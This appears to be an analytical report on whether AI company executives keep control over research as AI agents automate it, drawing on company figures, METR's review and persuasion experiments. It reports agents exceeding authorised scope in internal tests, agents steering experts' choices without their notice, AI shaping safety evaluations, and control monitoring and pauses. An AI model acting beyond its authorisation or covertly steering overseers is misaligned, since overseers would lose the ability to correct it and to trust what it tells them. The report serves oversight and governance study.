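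On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised.

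It is harder to tell which people decided. OpenAI names no individual decision-maker in its August and September posts on Astra. Its framework gives leadership the final say on safeguards, but some stops no longer need an executive. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A single run could therefore end without an executive's involvement. Executives probably did approve a pause of several weeks, because OpenAI described great costs and delays to its most advanced research, which staff would be unlikely to impose on their own.

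Executives also gave up some revenue. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a handful of partners. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was counting on income from defensive cybersecurity products, and that its new head of revenue had made selling them a priority.

### Do the stops show control or its absence?

One objection is that most of these stops came after agents had done something they shouldn't have, and executives who have to shut down their own training systems don't seem to be in control of them.

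Executives did lose control of how agents carried out particular tasks. But a factory manager who halts a production line after an accident she failed to prevent still controls whether the line runs. The incidents would be strong evidence against strategic control if executives had tried and failed to stop the work, or had felt unable to try. In August the stop took effect, and the large run stayed off until OpenAI chose to restart it. The restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed test results, so they were not merely reactions to damage already done.

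A better objection is that stopping a project is the easiest strategic decision for executives to keep. An executive needs only one convincing piece of bad news to halt a project, but to choose among ten research directions she needs to know something about all ten. She could be good at stopping projects when something goes wrong and still have almost no influence on where the research goes otherwise.

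OpenAI's own figures show that restricting one class of models can leave the total computing power allocated to research almost unchanged. In the week after the 7 August restrictions, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI also mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the computing power they could no longer use on Astra. Whoever imposed the restrictions limited the work on Astra, but researchers seem to have decided much of what replaced it. Those researchers were people, so this doesn't show control moving to AI. But if AI agents chose the replacement work next time, the same order from executives would leave more of the direction of research to AI.

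The stops are therefore good evidence that people at OpenAI and Anthropic can still halt training and withhold a model, but weak evidence about who chooses what to study or whether executives would notice a problem that their monitoring systems and tests had missed.

### More power for fewer people

Chan and colleagues also consider a future in which automation leaves AI companies with far fewer researchers. A handful of people could then decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks inside or outside the company. One of their sources for this concern, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson and colleagues, is mostly about political power. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has usually needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do the same jobs and were loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle.

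Refusal can matter a great deal even when few people are willing to refuse. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model that her safety team considers dangerous, and that each employee involved has a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If the release needs 50 employees, the chance that all of them go along with it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If it needs only five, the chance is about 77%. (This assumes that people decide independently, which they don't, since one objection often encourages others.)

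Some of Anthropic's safeguards rely on employees in this way. The company promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, accept anonymous reports of breaches, and protect the people who make them. If a breach report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. These safeguards work only if enough employees understand the research well enough to recognise a breach. Employees have also publicly pushed for restraint. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement from July 2026 that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed.

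It is still only a forecast that executives will gain control as AI shrinks the workforce, as is the prediction that agents will take over strategic decisions. Anthropic is still growing, and cited its growth as one reason it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. That change leaves fewer people able to check the executives' reasoning, but it came from secrecy in a larger company, not from losing staff to AI.

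It is also unclear whether agents would do whatever an executive wanted. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and agents might refuse even the chief executive if nobody could remove or bypass that training. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, companies should restrict the ability of all staff, including the chief executive, to get round the rules on how people may use their models. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations alone. Its firmer plans include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

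If power does concentrate, "executives" may be too broad a category, because the chief executive might gain control over the research while the board loses it. A board depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows, and on employees for warnings when that information is wrong. A company with fewer employees would have fewer people to give those warnings. Outside reviewers could partly replace them, and Anthropic's trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April 2026. But such reviews depend on access, and in the most extensive independent assessment so far, which the research organisation METR carried out at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

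### Control lost to rivals

Executives can also lose freedom of action without losing any control to AI. The clearest example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this pledge in February 2026.

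The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
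- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

This leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also makes a much weaker promise to strongly consider pausing in other situations.

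Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. No AI system took this decision away from them. If they felt forced, it was by competitors. One test is what an executive would do if every rival agreed to stop. If she would pause, competition is what limits her, but if she would carry on because the agents recommend it and she has no independent grounds for disagreeing, she has lost real authority to them. Both can happen together, for example if a rival hands reviews to AI to avoid the human bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes, and she does the same to keep up.

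In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to loosen the constraint. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Both men could make this commitment without their rivals' agreement, which coordination on pace would require.

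We should be a little sceptical when executives say that competition leaves them no choice, since this is also a convenient excuse. OpenAI did not make its August pause conditional on what rivals did, and it still prepared Astra for release in September. Executives can evidently pause for a few weeks despite competition. It is much less clear whether they could pause for a year, and neither company has tried.

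Anthropic may soon face this choice. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it disclosed in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale that it might soon meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and its models would then count as highly capable. The policy would require a delay only if Anthropic could show that no competitor was close behind or that its competitors' safeguards were strong. The first may be hard to show, because OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Anthropic could show neither, its executives would have to decide for themselves whether to slow down.

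## What AI companies' figures show about who decides

Anthropic's duty to delay depends partly on how far AI has sped up its own research, so someone has to measure that. Until recently, outsiders had to guess from benchmark scores and spending on computing power. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their researchers use AI, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does or how quickly research advances. They also provide some evidence about who makes decisions, but less than many readers have assumed.

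### The list of tasks behind the figures

Both companies drew on a list of research tasks that Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in June 2026. The three had found O\*NET too vague. Its closest match for an AI company's researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. Almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description.

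They therefore wrote their own list, using earlier literature and brainstorming. They split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times, and went into more detail where research taste matters, as in the choice of whether to scale up a training recipe. The tasks fall into six groups, which OpenAI summarises roughly like this:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
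- Design: research ideas and engineering plans
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, tests, hardware and the systems that serve models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models and outside research
- Communicate: findings, feedback, progress and decisions

Most strategic decisions belong in the first group. The automation level of the "Decide" tasks would probably be the best single measure of executives' control. But Anthropic has published only the share of its total work at each automation level, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

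Even a full breakdown would miss some decisions. Pistillo and colleagues note that the list covers what to include in the company's main model but leaves out safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. The list also describes research as people do it today, and Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in quite different ways. For example, they might never need to write a memo on their key findings if they can share them with each other directly.

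### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright published Anthropic's results in September 2026, in "Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs". Anthropic used Epoch AI's six-level scale and had its own models assign the ratings. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any subset Anthropic measured.

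If more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and Claude led 26%, then at least 64% was at AL3. By Anthropic's own measure, people still closely directed most of the company's research in August. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but much of that code presumably came from tasks that a person was steering in some detail.

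Claude models rated Claude's work, so the ratings may be unreliable. Suppose that AI led 20% of the work in August, and that the rating model correctly labelled 90% of this work but wrongly labelled 10% of the other work as AI-led. The reported share would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. With a similar error rate in February, the reported share would have been about 10% even if AI had led nothing, but Anthropic's figure for that month was below 1%. Rater error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase, unless the rating method changed or the kind of work that the model tends to mislabel became much more common.

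Raters can also miss decisions that were made outside the agent's records. A researcher may settle on an approach over lunch, then give an agent a one-line request. A rater who saw only the records would find a high-level request followed by a lot of independent work, and might rate the task AL4 even though the researcher had already made the choices that mattered.

The share of work that AI leads also depends on whether we count tasks or hours. If a person spends one hour choosing a research question and AI leads 40 hours of coding, AI has led half of the tasks but 98% of the hours. Both figures are correct, but they don't measure how much the choice of question mattered.

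Some people have extrapolated from this increase. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But two data points allow for very different forecasts. Assuming February's share was 1%, a straight line reaches 90% towards the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest in the middle, reaches it early that year. People still supervise and approve the work when AI leads 90% of it, and neither curve can be used to predict when they would stop.

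### Where the 26% could be

Suppose that a company has ten lines of research, each with ten tasks of equal size, and that AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. These are some of the ways in which the 26 could be spread out:

| Pattern | Tasks that AI leads | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Three tasks in six lines and two in the other four | Most tasks in every line |
| Concentrated | All the tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere | Only supervise and approve in two of the lines |
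| Mostly routine | Writing code and watching runs in every line, and writing progress reports in six | Choose questions and experiments, and interpret results |
| Mostly choices | Choosing experiments and interpreting results in every line, and choosing the question in six | Write the code, run the experiments and approve AI's choices |

The company would report 26% in all four cases. If the tasks are spread evenly, the head of research can ask what is going on in any line and expect an answer from someone who did most of the work. If the tasks are concentrated, nobody could tell her much about two of the lines without consulting the agents.

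It's often convenient for companies to hand neighbouring tasks to AI together, because an agent that has designed an experiment is well placed to run it and analyse the results. The Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment suggests that this already happens in places. The chance that AI would lead every task in at least one line is therefore probably higher than the roughly three in a million it would be if the 26 tasks were scattered at random.

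The last two patterns matter more for strategic decisions. AI has little direct say over the direction of research in the mostly routine pattern, but a great deal in the mostly choices pattern, where executives see only the proposals it has selected. I would guess Anthropic is nearer to the mostly routine pattern, because agents have been most useful for coding, but the 26% is not evidence for this guess.

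### What Apollo Research reads into the figure

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues interpret the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are handing off high-level decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But in the same report, they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of Handoff.

The figure doesn't show that Anthropic rated those decisions, that Claude leads them, or that leading them amounts to making them, and the summary is right only if all three are true. According to the report, the list of tasks omits at least some of the relevant decisions. A company-wide share doesn't show whether Claude leads the ones that are on the list. And since people approve the output at AL4, AI would prepare a deployment decision at that level and a person would authorise it.

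Pistillo and colleagues offer better evidence for their concern when they report that AI agents generate data and environments for testing new models, then summarise, filter and analyse the results. They also quote an admission from within the industry that teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". An executive who approves a release therefore relies on a safety assessment partly produced by AI. She still authorises the release, but AI has influenced what she knows about its dangers. This would be true whether Claude led 26% of the company's research or 5%.

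Some press coverage claims more human control than the evidence shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists METR's main findings and says that human researchers remain in control of the process. It seems to base this on METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. That finding describes who does the work, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions. Researchers could use AI as an assistant at every step and still follow its suggestions most of the time.

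### OpenAI's agent workdays

In its September report, OpenAI compared how long its agents run with how long its people work, counting eight hours of running time as one agent workday. The ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organisation started at 0.5, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It was 3.1 in mid-August and 5.7 by the time of OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

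The ratio of agent workdays to researcher workdays is more useful as a measure of how little attention people can give each hour of agent work. It does not show that agents do 5.7 times as much research as people, because an agent can run for hours and achieve nothing. A researcher who only supervised could spend two hours on each hour of agent time at a ratio of 0.5, but only about ten and a half minutes at 5.7. The actual time must be lower, since researchers also do other work and OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

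Researchers vary widely around this average, and those who delegate the most to agents have the least time to check each one. At its list prices, OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. iXBT adds that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% at least 16.

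In the September report, OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks. Code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

This fits OpenAI's claim that people still set its research priorities, but it's weak evidence. The company measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and decisions don't take much text. If an agent writes a 5,000-token memo that persuades a team to change direction, and other agents then produce 50 million tokens of code and analysis for the new plan, planning makes up 0.01% of the total.

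OpenAI also describes a change in how its researchers get help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined. The change probably saves everyone time, but it may also mean that fewer people hear about each other's problems, which is one way a head of research would normally learn that a project was in trouble.

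OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, which gives a rough idea of how much they depend on them. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. These answers are hypothetical, but if they are even roughly right, an executive who switched the agents off for a quarter would expect an outcry from her own researchers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that she could do it, but the drawbacks of doing so seem to be growing.

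OpenAI also has commercial reasons to publish such numbers, since companies that sell agents benefit when their own researchers appear to use them heavily. That doesn't make the 3.1 figure false, but OpenAI used it again in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from its products.

### How often agents succeed, and with how much help

The two reports also estimate how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

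The results vary a great deal by type of work. OpenAI and iXBT give these figures for individual kinds of task:

| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

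TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

"Launching training runs" means getting a run going, usually after someone has decided that it should happen. The figure for monitoring is more relevant to executives, because people who decide whether to continue an expensive run rely on whoever is watching it. Agents are already fairly good at monitoring, but they still fail about a fifth of the time. If a failure means that an agent missed a problem, the people above it may see no reason to intervene.

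The method makes it hard to learn much about strategic decisions from these rates. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks where it could establish the outcome. Strategic decisions are the most likely to be left out, because it may take a year to find out whether an agent recommended the right research direction, while it is usually clear by the end of the session whether it fixed a bug.

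The overall rates can also rise without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If a team gave its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates above. If the team then made monitoring 80% of the total, they would succeed 68% of the time. The overall rate can also fall while agents improve, because people tend to give better agents harder problems.

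According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. This is good evidence that people were steering the longer tasks. But an intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to abandoning the original question, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. If a task had no interventions, the researcher may have checked the work and found nothing to correct, or she may not have checked it.

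Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that AI is much less capable in real research than popular forecasts imply. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He largely leaves out Anthropic because it has not released comparably detailed data. If he is right, people will probably go on steering long projects for longer than those forecasts suggest. His argument applies less to decisions about direction, since agents can influence what a team studies next even if they cannot finish a long project alone.

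### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its specialists where the main ideas behind its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. According to iXBT, they mostly credited people. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stage in which a company refines a model's behaviour, said all the main ideas came from people, although models had helped implement them. Those who worked on pre-training, the earlier and more expensive stage, said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

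This bears more directly on who decides than any of the success rates, because it concerns initiation, the step in which someone generates a proposal. It is also easy to get wrong, because researchers have an interest in crediting themselves and may not remember who suggested what after weeks of working with an agent. The exceptions in pre-training are interesting because those researchers had little to gain from sharing the credit.

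Staff also thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher was not at all sure this advantage would last, and OpenAI's plans also suggest it might not. OpenAI says it now has a research "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions, with less human input or supervision.

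### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The figures so far come from companies describing themselves. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, raised the same problems.

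The second examination was much more thorough. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, spending on agents and internal documents about autonomous research contributions. Mowshowitz quotes the report as saying that METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of agreed topics but excluding particularly sensitive ones.

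METR mainly compared how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, grew before and after October 2025. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

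If we read the 80% as a share of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI's effect would then be much smaller than employees perceive. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company could still progress only twice as fast if computing power, long training runs or decisions held up the rest of the work.

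The doubling itself is open to doubt. METR acknowledged that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But acceleration could increase further as Anthropic automates more of its research.

These numbers don't measure who decides, since a company could double its speed while its executives still made every strategic decision themselves. The most direct evidence is what staff told METR. They said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, similarly said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, by METR's assessment, AI cannot yet independently make the most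 important contributions to training a model.

Speed could still reduce executives' control indirectly. If a research programme requires twice as many decisions a year, the same people have half as long for each. That would lower Aghion and Tirole's *E* unless AI also made proposals easier to understand.

The measurement also directly affects a strategic decision, because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had disclosed only that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. Whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold could determine which commitments apply, and for now its leaders decide that question using evidence that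 outsiders mostly cannot see.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose how much access it had received, that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data. It also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown whether human decisions were one of them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the material was commercially sensitive and could help others to accelerate too. METR said that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

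METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic allocated to safety, but this dropped out of the assessment's scope partway through, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Executives normally decide themselves how to divide computing power between safety and other research. Verifying the allocation would have let outsiders compare what Anthropic's leaders say they chose with how the company's computers were actually used, though it wouldn't have shown whether the leaders had relied on AI to make the choice.

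## Whether approving an AI proposal is a real decision

Anthropic's employees expect strategic work, which used to take about a fifth of their time, to become 90% of their job, with agents doing most of the rest, according to Inc. Russia. AI companies describe a similar division when they say that people still approve what their agents produce. This is only reassuring if those people weigh each proposal against the alternatives and would refuse a bad one. They might instead adopt the agent's reasoning and come to think of it as their own.

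### An experiment with hidden preferences

Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom? How AI Agents Shape Experts' Research Judgment Calls* (2026). According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to try to establish what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code and eleven chose to work without an AI agent. All had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand or end a programme that gave farms advice.

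The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare results, which farms to cover and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options. For example, productivity could mean yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

The researchers secretly flipped a coin to decide which option each agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to drop it if the evidence pointed the other way. On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rates as 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the coverage.

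We should compare the 86% with 50%, because an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still agree with the coin about half the time. This would be true even if every analyst preferred yield per hectare, since the agent would also favour it in about half of the cases. If *a* is the rate of agreement and the coin falls evenly, the effect of the agent's preference is

2*a* − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

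The analysts were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined roughly 72% of the choices and the analysts' own views the rest.

This calculation excludes the eleven people who worked alone. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the eleven made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the fifty with an agent. They had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the agent. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think the analysts would have done better work alone.

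### What the analysts thought had happened

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in only 6% when it agreed, so the agent often changed their minds. But they kept their original preference in the other 40% of disagreements.

Analysts who had not stated a view seem to have been easier to influence. If the agent opposed half of the stated preferences, as a coin flip would tend to produce, the analysts who held them ended up agreeing with it in (94% + 60%) / 2 = 77% of cases. The overall figure was 86%, so agreement must have been above 86% where nobody had stated a view. An executive who first thinks about a question when she receives the agent's proposal is in that position. Writing down a view beforehand might help her, but the experiment didn't test this, and the analysts with early opinions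 may simply have known more.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said explicitly that the arguments came from AI. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the analysts who acknowledged its leading role.

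People were bad at noticing this kind of influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the estate agents' judgement as much as the students', even though the estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and neighbourhood.

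We should therefore give little weight to approvers' reports that they decided independently. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's finding that its specialists mostly credited people with the main ideas behind its recent models. They may be right, but if an agent had prompted some of those ideas, many of the specialists might not have known.

### From the analyst to the executive

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, the closest thing in the experiment to a go/no-go decision. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The evidence for this effect is also weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a *p*-value of 0.037 without adjustments, but 0.069 in the main model, which accounts for differences between participants. The usual cut-off is 0.05, and both values come from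 one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass.

The researchers attribute this to the analysts having, by this stage, numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, a 3–4% improvement in productivity. This is mildly good news for executives. If a head of research decides in advance how much a training recipe must improve a test score before she will fund a large run, an agent is less able to persuade her to fund a weak one.

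But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the number. Suppose that yield per hectare rose by 5% and yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst who applied the threshold correctly would recommend expansion under the first measure but not under the second, so whoever picked the measure would have decided the outcome. The executive might never learn that there had been a choice of measure. She would read a recommendation signed by an experienced analyst that contained the agent's arguments but probably didn't mention the agent.

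It is unclear how well the 86% figure would hold for a real research decision. The study covered a single task (UA.News, *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*), and the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect. Agents in everyday use may have weaker preferences or present both options. The analysts also had nothing at stake in the fictional cooperative, whereas an executive may lose her job over a failed project. Such accountability does seem to help. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

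Other differences make executives more vulnerable than the analysts. The analysts spent about an hour with the data and had the training to judge each choice, while an executive may have ten minutes and a summary. I expect her to be harder to steer on questions she has thought about for years, such as which field to work in, and easier to steer on the technical choices that determine which projects look promising.

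### Wrong answers and confident forecasts

Both options in the Anthropic experiment were reasonable, so it didn't test whether people would also accept a bad proposal. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied that question in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Their participants solved short reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

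Participants with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the assistant was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made them more confident, even though it misled them on some of the puzzles.

TecnoAndroid also describes a study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro that supports the same conclusion. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. People who saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, were much less likely to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

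These results apply only partly to executives. Each puzzle took a minute and had one correct answer, which a participant could find by thinking harder. Executives can't check a research proposal against a known answer, but they can usually consult colleagues and compare it with budgets and past projects. The drop in "I don't know" answers seems the most relevant finding, because executives can often postpone a decision until someone has run another experiment. If a fluent proposal makes a question feel settled, they may commit money too early.

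An experiment published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 studied people closer to the executives this report is about. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders showed more than 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip company Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT while others talked to their peers, and everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident than the peer group, and made worse forecasts.

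Unlike the Anthropic experiment, this one includes a comparison with human advice. It suggests that colleagues restrain one another in a way a chatbot may not, perhaps because nobody wants to look naive in front of their peers. An executive committee that discusses a proposal might therefore resist an agent's influence better than an executive who reads it alone, provided its members haven't all asked the same agent first.

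However, everyone was forecasting only Nvidia's share price. If it had jumped that month, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate, so the finding that they forecast badly is weaker than the finding that they became more optimistic. The participants also used a 2025 chatbot to predict something that professional investors struggle to predict. Current agents can gather data and test their own claims, which may make their advice better, and perhaps also harder to reject when it is wrong.

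### When agreement is sensible

A person who approves nearly all of an agent's proposals may be right to do so if nearly all of them are good. Shaw and Nave's results give this some support. Accuracy rose by 25 points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. At those rates, people do better with the assistant on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, and few companies would use an agent that was right less often.

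A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Two executives might each receive 100 proposals, of which 90 are good. The first studies them all and approves only the 90 good ones. The second approves 90 at random, on average 81 good ones and nine bad ones. Their approval rates are identical, and we could only tell them apart by looking at what they did with the bad proposals.

The analysts can make a similar defence. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence. The analysts weren't foolish to go along with the agent, because they had no reason to suspect that a coin toss had determined its recommendation, and either option would have produced a respectable analysis.

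But the coin still determined most of the choices. The reply gives a reason to think the analysts weren't careless, but it doesn't show that they were in control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, accepting a proposal can be rational for someone with formal authority even though the proposer has real authority. An executive could reasonably accept this arrangement when the proposer's preferences match her own or don't matter much.

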